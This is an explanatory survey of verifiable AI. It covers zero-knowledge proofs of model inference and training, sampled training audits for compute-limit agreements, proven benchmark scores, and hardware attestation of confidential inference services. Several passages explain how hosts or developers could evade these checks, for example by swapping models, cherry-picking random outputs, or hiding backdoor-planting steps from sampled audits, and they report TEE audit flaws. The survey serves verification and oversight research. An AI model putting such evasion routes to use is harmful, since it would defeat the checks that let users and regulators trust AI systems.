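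DeepProve saves work by proving an answer after the model has finished it. A model has to generate tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. Once the answer exists, a single pass over the prompt and answer gives the scores at every position. The prover then only has to show that each token in the answer was the right choice. Gailly and colleagues report proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models, with no significant loss of accuracy. They also report that checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, the 300-token answer takes three and a half minutes to prove. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

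Sanjaya and colleagues' own system, zkComposer, addresses the memory problem by cutting the model into sections and proving each one separately. A dishonest prover could end one section with certain numbers and start the next with others, so the prover must commit to the numbers at each boundary, and the proofs on both sides use the same commitment. Proving the sections in parallel made proofs for GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT's. Proving them one after another cut peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

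Customers who don't need the full guarantees of a zero-knowledge proof have faster options. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes a check for services that already use secure multi-party computation, in which several servers compute jointly on data that none of them can read. On one pass through Llama-2-7B, this check was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method the researchers compared it with.

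### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the company built with academic cryptographers and people from blockchain companies. The test model was Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick.

Another open-source system, VerInf, had already proved a computation by this model, but the proof was hard to use. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of FlashProve's technical report, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove one pass over 1,000 tokens. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. A FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, about 5,000 times smaller. Checking it takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds with one, so a customer does not need a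 powerful machine. The proving times are harder to compare because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer, and FlashProve ran on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip.

FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that blockchain networks such as Starknet also use this family of proofs, and that Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers. Checking random blocks of a file usually misses a single altered block. Systems of this kind solve this problem by first encoding the data with an error-correcting code, which spreads every number over the whole encoded file. Changing one weight then changes a large share of the file, so a modest number of random checks will almost certainly find the change.

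Encoding Maverick's weights and committing to them takes about 39 minutes. The host does this once, and the result covers about 16 million requests. The customer downloads roughly 6.5 megabytes once and then one proof per request.

Three choices account for much of the later stage's speed. The first concerns Maverick's mixture-of-experts structure. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks one of them for each token. One further expert runs for every token. As a result, only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are used for any one token. FlashProve proves the work of the experts that ran, proves that the router picked correctly, and hides which experts were picked.

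FlashProve also keeps the weights, about 232 gigabytes, in the computer's ordinary memory and moves them to the chip in sections, so it needs only one 80-gigabyte H100 if the computer has about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The remaining gain comes from batching. Proving a single request takes about 58 seconds. Proving 24 together takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each, partly because they share the checks against the weight commitment. This raises the rate from about 17 tokens per second to about 110. A batch of 64 reached 123 tokens per second, but Razzaq reports that the project's guide lists that setting as unreliable on 80-gigabyte chips.

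### What the 110 tokens per second include

The rate of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. Sun reports that in the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. The system therefore checked about one output token every nine seconds.

The main test is better than that suggests. The team also ran a version that checked every token of the reply, and the proving time did not measurably change, because the prover has to process the whole window anyway and comparing scores at a few hundred more positions adds little work. This second test covered 39.1 reply tokens per second, which implies replies of about 360 tokens. That rate is the more useful figure for a customer who wants a whole answer checked.

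The limit of 1,024 tokens is a more serious restriction. The prompt and reply together can be perhaps 800 words of English. That is enough for a question about a short email, but not for a contract, a long conversation, or most of the work of AI agents, which read files and accumulate long histories.

The proof confirms that the checked token had the highest score at its position, but hosts usually pick tokens with some randomness. Extending the proof to random picks would require the host to take its random numbers from a source it could not influence. Otherwise the host could generate several answers, keep the one it preferred, and truthfully prove that the model could have produced it.

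Anthropic's researchers took a third party's public 4-bit version of Maverick and converted it to integer arithmetic. The model they timed for comparison used 8-bit floating-point numbers, as a commercial host might. A host that wanted to prove its answers would have to serve customers the integer version or explain the mismatches between the two versions' answers.

With FlashProve, the host replies at normal speed, keeps a record, and proves the computation later on separate hardware. Proving a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, and a customer could act on a tampered answer in the meantime. If an attacker has used the answers to smuggle out secrets, the proof will reveal the tampering too late to recover the secrets.

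### How far the formal proofs reach

Anthropic's model Claude helped to build FlashProve. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team found Claude's choices hard to audit and therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The Lean proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

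The release includes two programs for checking FlashProve's proofs. One, written in Lean, is slow and serves as a reference; the team has shown that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other, written in C++, is meant for everyday use. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the two agreed on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ program handles ordinary proofs correctly, but weaker evidence that it would reject a proof an attacker had designed to exploit a bug in it. A customer in a high-value dispute could also run the Lean program.

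Pogorelec also reports that the team does not promise the system's paper, Lean protocol and running code all match, a gap Anthropic acknowledges. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to read the definitions to check whether they describe the intended model and claim. The release includes a visual tool to help with this.

No part of the program that produces the proofs has been formally verified. A bug in it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, so the risk to customers is small. The host faces a greater risk because the program also generates the random masks that protect the host's weights, and a mistake in them could leak information about the weights while every proof still passed.

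Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". In one use it imagines, a company about to release a piece of software could prove that a certain model had spent at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in it and found none. One H100 could produce the proofs in about two and a half hours, or seven if only reply tokens count toward the million. But with the current prototype, the search would have to be split into roughly a thousand separate attempts, each too short to take in more than a small part of the code.

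### Attestable's figures

The company Attestable published results for its own prover in August 2026, labelled as alpha results with much optimisation still to come. According to noze, the tests used Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100. The prover handled a single sequence of 16,000 tokens at 53 tokens per second, and four sequences of 4,000 tokens at 77 tokens per second. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 MiB in size, and a processor checked them in 157 to 648 milliseconds.

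On these figures, Attestable's proofs are less than half the size of FlashProve's, take a fraction of the time to check, and cover sixteen times as much text. FlashProve handles more tokens per second, but this comparison understates Attestable's performance because Gemma 4 31B uses nearly all of its 31 billion parameters for every token, while Maverick uses only 17 billion. Multiplying tokens per second by active parameters gives about 1.9 trillion for FlashProve's batch of 24, and 1.6 and 2.4 trillion for Attestable's two tests. The two systems are close on this crude measure, which leaves out the computation needed for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows faster than the length of the text.

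The two systems still should not be ranked, because a designer can make proofs smaller and faster to check by accepting a higher chance that a forgery passes. FlashProve is designed for 128-bit security, meaning a forger should need about 2^128 attempts. According to noze, Attestable did not name its proof system or publish the parameters outsiders would need to work out its security level. It also left out the total proving time and the memory the prover needs. Anyone with an H100 can download FlashProve and repeat its tests.

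### The cost of proving a sample

Producing a FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same request with vLLM, a popular program for running models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Proving every answer would be impractical for most services. One H100 would need about 15 weeks to prove a million requests of 1,024 tokens each.

A host could instead prove a random sample. If it proves a fraction s of its requests at an overhead of k, it adds s × k to its computing cost:

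| Share of requests proved | Added cost at 72 times | Added cost at 94 times |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7,200% | 9,400% |
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The baseline in these figures is prefill, the stage in which a model reads a text in one pass. Generating a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token, so the relative overhead would be smaller than in the table for a service with long replies. For a small host that proves requests one at a time instead of waiting to collect 24, the overhead rises from 72 times to about 450 times.

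Checking proofs takes much less computation than producing them. Proving a sample of 1 in 1,000 from a million requests would produce about 19 gigabytes of proofs, which one ordinary computer could check in under five hours.

The assurance a sample gives depends on how often the host cheats. If the host substitutes a cheaper model on a fraction f of n requests, and a fraction s of requests is sampled, the chance of sampling at least one substitution is 1 − (1 − f·s)^n. A host that cheats on one request in ten, with 1 in 1,000 requests sampled, has a 63% chance of being caught within 10,000 requests and a 95% chance within 30,000. Someone other than the host has to choose the sample, and only after the host has sent its answers. Otherwise the host could use the promised model only for the requests it knew it would have to prove.

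Sampling therefore works well against a host that routinely swaps models to save money, because the saving depends on doing it often. It is a poor defence against an attacker who tampers with one important answer, since if only 1 in 1,000 answers is checked, that answer has a 99.9% chance of being missed. To catch this, customers would need the right to demand a proof of any particular answer, and the host would have to keep the records needed to produce it.

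## Proofs about training runs and test results

A proof about an answer takes the model's weights as given, but regulators and rival developers may also want evidence of how the developer produced them. A proof of training would show that the developer started from committed data and weights, followed a stated procedure, and ended with the weights it now uses.

### Why training is harder to prove than an answer

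In each step of training, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples (the forward pass). The training program then calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a leading training run involves millions of forward and backward passes. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a complete proof has to cover every step and link them in order.

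Proving even one training step is a large task, because the prover must account for every intermediate value in the forward and backward passes. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a light form of training on a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

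Developers also spread the work over many chips, which constantly exchange partial results. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. The training program also draws random numbers, for example to shuffle the data, so the developer has to record how the program generated them for anyone to be able to retrace the run.

Rounding causes further trouble in training, because rounding errors depend on the order of addition and each step carries any differences into the next. Developers can prevent these differences by fixing the order. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that Google trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. Even with a fixed order, a developer that trains in floating point but proves an integer version, as the usual proof systems require, has proved a different computation from the one that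 produced its weights.

### From logistic regression to fine-tuning

The earliest well-known result, by Garg, Goel and colleagues in 2023, covered logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted features to predict a yes or no. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024), a summary by one of the co-authors, reports that proving took about 4,000 times as much work as training on a 4-gigabyte dataset. The team started from a type of proof that takes little computation to produce but grows with the computation being proved. The training data made up the largest part of the proof, so they replaced it with polynomial commitments, which made the proof less than a tenth the size of the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training and proving took 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144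 examples with 1,024 features each, and that the proof was 350 megabytes.

Proofs of training for neural networks followed soon after. Once training is over, the prover has the intermediate values of every step, so it need not prove the steps in order. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this to combine the proofs for different layers and steps. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), it took less than a second per step on a graphics chip for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters.

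Kaizen, published in 2024, keeps the proof short no matter how long the training run is. The proof for each step shows that the step is correct and that the prover had a valid proof for the step before, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and it is only 1.36 megabytes. The test model was a simplified version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million parameters. Proving took 15 minutes per step, 24 times faster than general-purpose methods of the same kind, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025). At that rate, a modest run of 10,000 steps would need 104 days of proving.

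ZkAudit, also from 2024, covers the training data as well as the training. The developer proves statements about the data and the weights while keeping both secret. With such a system, an auditor could ask what share of the examples came from a certain website, and the developer could release the figure with a proof that it was computed from the committed dataset. However, the proofs reveal the training procedure, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability* points out, and many developers treat that as a trade secret.

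Work on larger models has concentrated on fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. In LoRA, a popular method, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. VeriLoRA, which Wang of the Xia team co-wrote, proves single LoRA training steps on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On one A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, each proof takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A model fine-tuned this way would still depend on an original training run that nobody has proved.

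### Checking a sample of a large run

In a June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an auditor doesn't need a proof of every step. They set out a design for checking random pieces of a large training run while it is under way. Nobody has built the full system.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that fixes three things: a training specification, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the starting weights. The specification describes the architecture, the number formats, the order of the data and the source of random numbers. The auditor sees only its hash, so the architecture stays secret.
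2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, in which each link also fixes the earlier ones.
4. Devices that the auditor trusts copy the traffic on the network cables between servers and hash it.
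5. The auditor signs the end of a stretch of the chain, which freezes it, and only then reveals a random choice of step, of a table of numbers within that step, and of entries in the table.
6. The developer reloads the weights for that step, runs it again, and proves that the chosen entries match the published hashes and follow correctly from their inputs. If the table also travelled over the network, the entries must match the auditor's hashes of the traffic too.

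The network devices tie the record to traffic that the auditor observed independently. Without them, every hash would come from the developer, who could publish hashes of an invented run while the chips did something else.

The design also handles rounding differently from earlier systems. Freivalds's check on matrix products can reject a correct result in floating-point arithmetic, because the two sides of the check add numbers in different orders and may not match. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recompute individual entries inside the proof and reproduce the chip's rounding exactly. Each multiplication and addition then takes about 90 basic operations in the proof, which is far too many for a whole matrix, so the auditor samples 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 1 in 10^20.

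Small changes are easier to hide. If one entry in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of that size misses it 63% of the time. Changes to a few training steps are also easy to miss. The paper's example budget provides for roughly 10,600 challenges in a run of 100,000 steps, and most of them check only one operation. If a developer tampered with a single step, the chance that at least one challenge landed on it would be about 10%. This matters little when checking a rule about the total amount of computation, but a great deal when looking for a few examples that plant a backdoor.

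### The price, and what could change it

For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs would rise by about 2 to 10%, including 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points for hashing. Answering the auditor's challenges would cost about $326,000, or about 0.3%. The most expensive kind of challenge is a complete proof of one step, which costs around $14,000 and takes seven hours on 1,024 chips, so the example budget includes only ten.

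Most of the estimated overhead, 1.6 to 8.2%, comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. The researchers measured this overhead on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s, and it rose with the length of the training texts. Extending the result to 16,384 chips is a large extrapolation. Large runs also commonly split single layers across the chips inside a server, and the existing settings that make this communication deterministic reduce its bandwidth by 64 to 89%. The estimate holds only if engineers can write a replacement without that loss.

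The storage needed depends on how far back the auditor wants to look. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which is small for a data centre of this size. Keeping all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The developer could instead save a copy occasionally and answer a challenge about an older step by restarting from the nearest earlier copy and repeating the steps in between.

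The paper estimates that a proof of concept will take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips. It lists thirteen open problems and singles out three: fixing the order of addition in the attention step with little extra computation, matching network traffic to the numbers inside the model, and producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass at a useful scale. It describes the last as the riskiest, since a fundamental obstacle there would require redesigning the protocol. Kaizen and zkDL had already proved backward passes for networks with 10 million parameters, but in field arithmetic. Nobody has done it for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that AI chips use.

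Hardware faults could also complicate an audit. Chips occasionally produce a wrong bit without reporting an error, and the paper estimates that this would happen between 100 and 1,000 times in a run of this size. If a challenge covered one of these errors, an honest developer's rerun would not match its own published hash. A dishonest developer could pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

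The design covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, such as Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own output. It also leaves out runs spread over several data centres and traffic between chips in the same server. The authors regard all of these as extensions, but they describe mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning as increasingly important to the leading models. Even if the 36-month estimate held, the first version would not cover much of current practice.

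### Why another estimate is 500,000 times

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times the computation needed for the training itself. That figure applies to earlier methods, which prove every operation. The figure of a few per cent is lower because it covers only keeping a record that an auditor can check and proving a small sample.

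In the newer design, proving all 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget, and the proofs would still check only a sample of the entries in each matrix. Checking every entry would multiply the work by roughly another 100,000, bringing the total to more than a million times the cost of training. A full proof in this design would therefore be no cheaper than Baker and colleagues' figure suggests. The saving comes from sampling, which works only if the developer can rerun steps exactly, can't predict the auditor's choices, and can't tamper with the network devices. Both figures are estimates, and no one has tested either on a large run.

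### Limits on computation and international agreements

The most immediate use of proofs about training would be to check how much computation went into a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. A United States executive order, revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10^26. Under both rules, regulators relied on figures from the developers.

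Under the June 2026 design, the developer would commit to a maximum number of operations before training. Each proof would then include a running total and show that it was still below the limit. A developer could try to exceed the limit secretly by training a larger model than declared, using more data or running more steps, but each of these leaves fairly obvious traces. Wider layers change the shape of the Merkle tree over the weights, and extra layers or steps produce extra network traffic. If a developer trained on twice the committed data, half the steps would use examples missing from the dataset's Merkle tree, and opening the inputs of seven random steps would reveal this with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

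An agreement between rival states has to cover more than one declared run. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four checks: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it complied with the rules, whether the declared data centres also did undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. A proof of training helps most with the first check, and network devices can help with the third. A proof about a declared run can't reveal another run in a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

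Baker and colleagues rely on several independent sources of evidence, including security features in chips, network devices, power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Human sources need the least new technology. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Gemini list 1,254, so a state hiding a large project would probably need many people to keep quiet. Human sources are less useful if a determined government can run the project with only a few people, and automation may reduce the number it needs.

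Baker and colleagues propose checking declared training by rerunning random parts of it on a separate computer cluster that both sides guard. This avoids zero-knowledge proofs, but the developer has to let its weights and data into the cluster. Cankaya takes a similar approach in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Evidence would go into a sealed room inside the monitored site, and only an agreed result would come out. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback, for use "if and when they mature". Cankaya wants hardware that the parties could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, so a three-year research programme would be too slow.

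Cankaya also questions whether total computation is the right thing to check, because it reveals little about what a model is for, or whether a state is using an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Cankaya wants a record that can identify every run of a model. That would support many more rules, but the checking system could then access a record of users' requests, so the safeguards on what leaves the sealed room would matter even more.

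Arms control agreements don't always include such checks. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors verify commitments under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 with no verification regime. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the tools for checking AI need to exist before negotiations start, because states can't write a check into a treaty if nobody knows how to carry it out.

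### Proving a test score

Many users care more about how well a model performs than about how its developer trained it. A test has a limited number of answers, so existing proofs of inference can cover it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) described a general method for this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They built it with a toolkit from EZKL, a company where several of them worked.

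The developer converts the model into a form suitable for proofs, runs it on a labelled test set as usual, and then produces a proof for each answer. Every proof contains the same hash of the secret weights. The developer publishes the proofs together with the score. A customer who later receives an answer from the deployed model can ask for a proof of that answer and compare its hash with the published one. If they match, the same model produced the answer and the test results. As with FlashProve, the proof can be produced after the answer, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

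The developer also has to decide how much to reveal. If it publishes all the individual proofs, anyone can recalculate the score and look for problems that the original test was not meant to find. For example, a face recognition system with good overall accuracy might do much worse on some groups of people. But competitors could use the published answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead wrap the individual proofs in another proof that reveals only the final score, but this takes more computation and also hides those other problems.

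South and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers, simple statistical models and small language models. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the largest of these had about 250,000 parameters. Newer provers make much larger models practical. At FlashProve's batch rate of 9.3 seconds per request, one H100 could prove a 400-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 short test questions in about 2.6 hours. Long tasks still wouldn't fit into FlashProve's window. A proof of the answers doesn't cover the marking either. Marking a programming test, for instance, requires running the code the model wrote to see whether it works, and a complete proof would have to include that step.

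A proven score can still mislead if the developer knew the questions in advance and trained on them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fixing the order of steps. The auditor announces what it will measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the questions, when it is too late for the developer to adapt the model to them. The developer sees the questions once the test begins, so the auditor needs new ones for the next test.

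The measure can be the model's average error, its success on a particular task, or the gap in error between two groups. The auditor can also test a single text, because an unusually low error suggests that the model has memorised it. For passages of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of the main components and leave out parts of a complete proof.

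Liang and colleagues present the system as a proof of training because a developer can use it to show that training achieved a stated result. Producing the proof takes the same amount of work however many steps the run took, since the proof doesn't cover any of them. A developer that had copied someone else's weights could pass the check just as easily, so the method can't replace a proof of the training run itself for a regulator who wants to know about data or computation.

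### Certifying every input in a range

Certification makes a claim about all the inputs in a range, whereas a test covers only the inputs the tester tried. A certificate of robustness shows that no small change to a given input, such as slightly brighter pixels in a photograph, would change the model's decision. A certificate of individual fairness shows that the model treats similar people alike, for example two loan applicants who differ only in sex.

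Nobody can try every possible input, so one common method calculates with intervals. For example, if part of a network computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, the result must be between 1.2 and 1.8. The certifier computes such bounds layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the model's decision is above the highest possible score for any other, the decision can't change for any input in the range.

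*Azkaban* (Das, Baluta and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier zero-knowledge versions of such certificates handled rounding incorrectly. The underlying methods assume exact real numbers, but a proof system works with a limited number of digits. Suppose a model passes if its lowest margin is at least zero, and its true lowest margin is −0.004. Rounded to the nearest hundredth, the margin becomes 0.00, and the model passes. The cryptographic proof would be valid, because the prover carried out the rounded calculation correctly, but the certificate would be false. Proof systems often round more coarsely than ordinary software, which makes such errors larger.

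Interval calculations remain reliable if the program always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With this rounding, the margin in the example becomes −0.01 and the model fails. Some models that should be certified will therefore narrowly fail. Azkaban provides interval operations that stay reliable inside a zero-knowledge proof, including efficient methods for division and sums of products. Its fairness proofs are up to two orders of magnitude faster than those of the best earlier system, and it is the first system to certify robustness in zero knowledge. It supports feed-forward and convolutional networks, which are common in classification and image recognition, but not yet the large language models that most of the other proposals address.

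## Attestation by secure hardware

Proofs about training and inference take a lot of computation because the prover has to turn a model's arithmetic into a form that a verifier can check. Attestation avoids this work by having the host run ordinary software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor. The chip signs a report of which software it loaded. The verifier relies on the chip to report correctly and on the software to do what its source code says, without checking the arithmetic.

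### From power-on to the first key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which begins when the machine starts.

1. Each stage of start-up hashes the code of the next stage before running it, and adds the hash to a register in the chip. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The program in the protected area generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the secret one in protected memory.
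3. The chip signs a report containing the register's value and the program's public key. The signing key traces back to one that the chip's maker installed.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the published values for the software it expects.
5. If they match, the verifier encrypts its secret with the program's public key and sends it.

A customer can check the attestation before sending a prompt. When a developer runs its model on someone else's machines, a keyserver checks the attestation automatically before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

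Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. If the register holds r, adding a measurement h replaces r with H(r, h), where H is a hash function. If the register starts at 0 and the firmware, operating system and inference program have hashes f, s and p, it ends at H(H(H(0, f), s), p). If a host swaps in a different operating system, the firmware records the new hash before that system runs. The new system can't erase the record and would have to break the hash function to reach the published value.

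A published value is useful only if people know which software it stands for. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to read the source code. If the build is reproducible, each party can also compile the code and confirm that it gets the same measurement. The list of accepted values must also be kept up to date, because if a keyserver still accepts an old version with a known flaw, an attacker can run that version and receive the keys.

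The check does not cover anything the software loads after the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in the protected AI service in WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. Eight were serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. In one case, the system read some of its configuration after the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run other code without changing the attestation report.

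A report on the inference program likewise doesn't identify the model's weights unless the program hashes them and includes the hash in the report. Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. Some checks passed with the wrong model, and others passed without evidence that the processor and the graphics chip had worked on the same request.

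### Whom the verifier has to trust

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review for the security company NCC Group, that cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted data are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI. The hardware therefore has to process the prompt unencrypted. They conclude that customers have to trust the hardware's maker, which could always build chips that secretly leak the data.

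The maker also has to protect its signing keys. Anyone who obtains one can sign a report about software that no protected chip ever ran, and a verifier can't tell that report from a genuine one. The verifier also depends on the published software having no serious flaw, and on whoever controls the building where the chip sits. Anthropic says in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, its summary of the design it produced with Pattern Labs, that it will rely on its compute providers for physical security for now.

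The protected area must also include the accelerator, which is the graphics chip or similar processor that does most of the model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100 has its own protections and can exchange encrypted data with a TEE on the main processor. If an accelerator lacks these protections, engineers can give the TEE exclusive control of it, but data then travels between the two chips unencrypted, which allows some attacks.

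### What Apple, Google and Anthropic let outsiders check

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a phone encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public, append-only log. Apple promised to publish the software image of every release within 90 days of adding it to the log, along with tools for running a version of it on a Mac. Outside researchers can therefore inspect the program that handles the data and confirm, for example, that it has no remote login for Apple's staff and no general-purpose logging.

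They can't inspect the chips in the same way. Apple designs the servers' processors, and Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple says it photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and that an unaffiliated observer monitors the inspection when the server reaches the data centre. Apple (2025) also published a SOC 3 report, a standard public report on internal controls, about the system that prepares the servers. Users still have to trust the manufacturing process.

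In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of every Google machine in the service. Attestation of components that could leak user data if compromised has to rest on hardware from at least two independent makers, so that one stolen key is not enough to fake it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple also built open-source software for the host machines. Some protections were still missing at the announcement, and Apple planned to add them during a summer preview.

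Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It uses TEEs on AMD processors and a hardened version of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the company publishes the hash of each server program in a ledger before the program handles any traffic. An outsider who has only the hash can see that a program has changed but not what it does.

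In that first release, Google itself checked its servers' attestations against internal reference values. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the phone holds a fixed public key, and a Google key store holds the matching private key. The key store decrypts data for a server only after Borg Prime, the system that manages Google's computing jobs, has approved the server's attestation. Users therefore have to trust Google that the check happened. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases, and Trail of Bits lists an audit of the service dated September 2026.

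The NCC Group review took 100 person-days and left out AMD's hardware. It found strong protection against a rogue employee, but concluded that Google as an organisation could still expose user data by having Borg Prime approve a modified server. The reviewers regard this power as unavoidable because Google makes the chips. Apple has a similar power over its own chips, but an internal approval would not be enough, because its phones check measurements against a public log. Apple would have to misuse its hardware keys, hide a flaw in its chips or change the phones' software.

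The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, dates from June 2025. A small program called the loader decrypts weights and prompts and passes them to the accelerator. Most of the inference software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often without weakening security. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build server has then signed.

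Anthropic presented this as early research, with no product for an outsider to check. If Anthropic ran the only keyserver, its customers would depend on it to release keys only to approved software. Anthropic says it is exploring an alternative in which other parties validate the code and run independent keyservers. The design would protect Anthropic's weights against theft as well as its users' data, so the company has its own reason to build it. Another AI developer, Cohere, already offers a protected service. Its *Security Model* says that even the operator of the underlying machines can't read prompts or responses, and lists the threats the design does not address.

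### Testing a model without revealing it or the questions

A TEE can let an auditor test a secret model with secret questions without either side learning the other's secrets. *Auditor in a box* describes the basic arrangement. Both sides sign a plan that specifies the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs to release. Each then sends its encrypted data to a TEE that runs only that plan. The plan needs careful reading because a test program could reveal the model's weights by printing them as its "result".

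OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used GPT-2 as a harmless stand-in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset as one for the institute's questions. A researcher wrote the test program using made-up data in the same format. Both organisations approved the program and sent their files to a protected H100 on Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 71 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. Agreeing on the computation took most of the remaining time, even with everyone on the same call.

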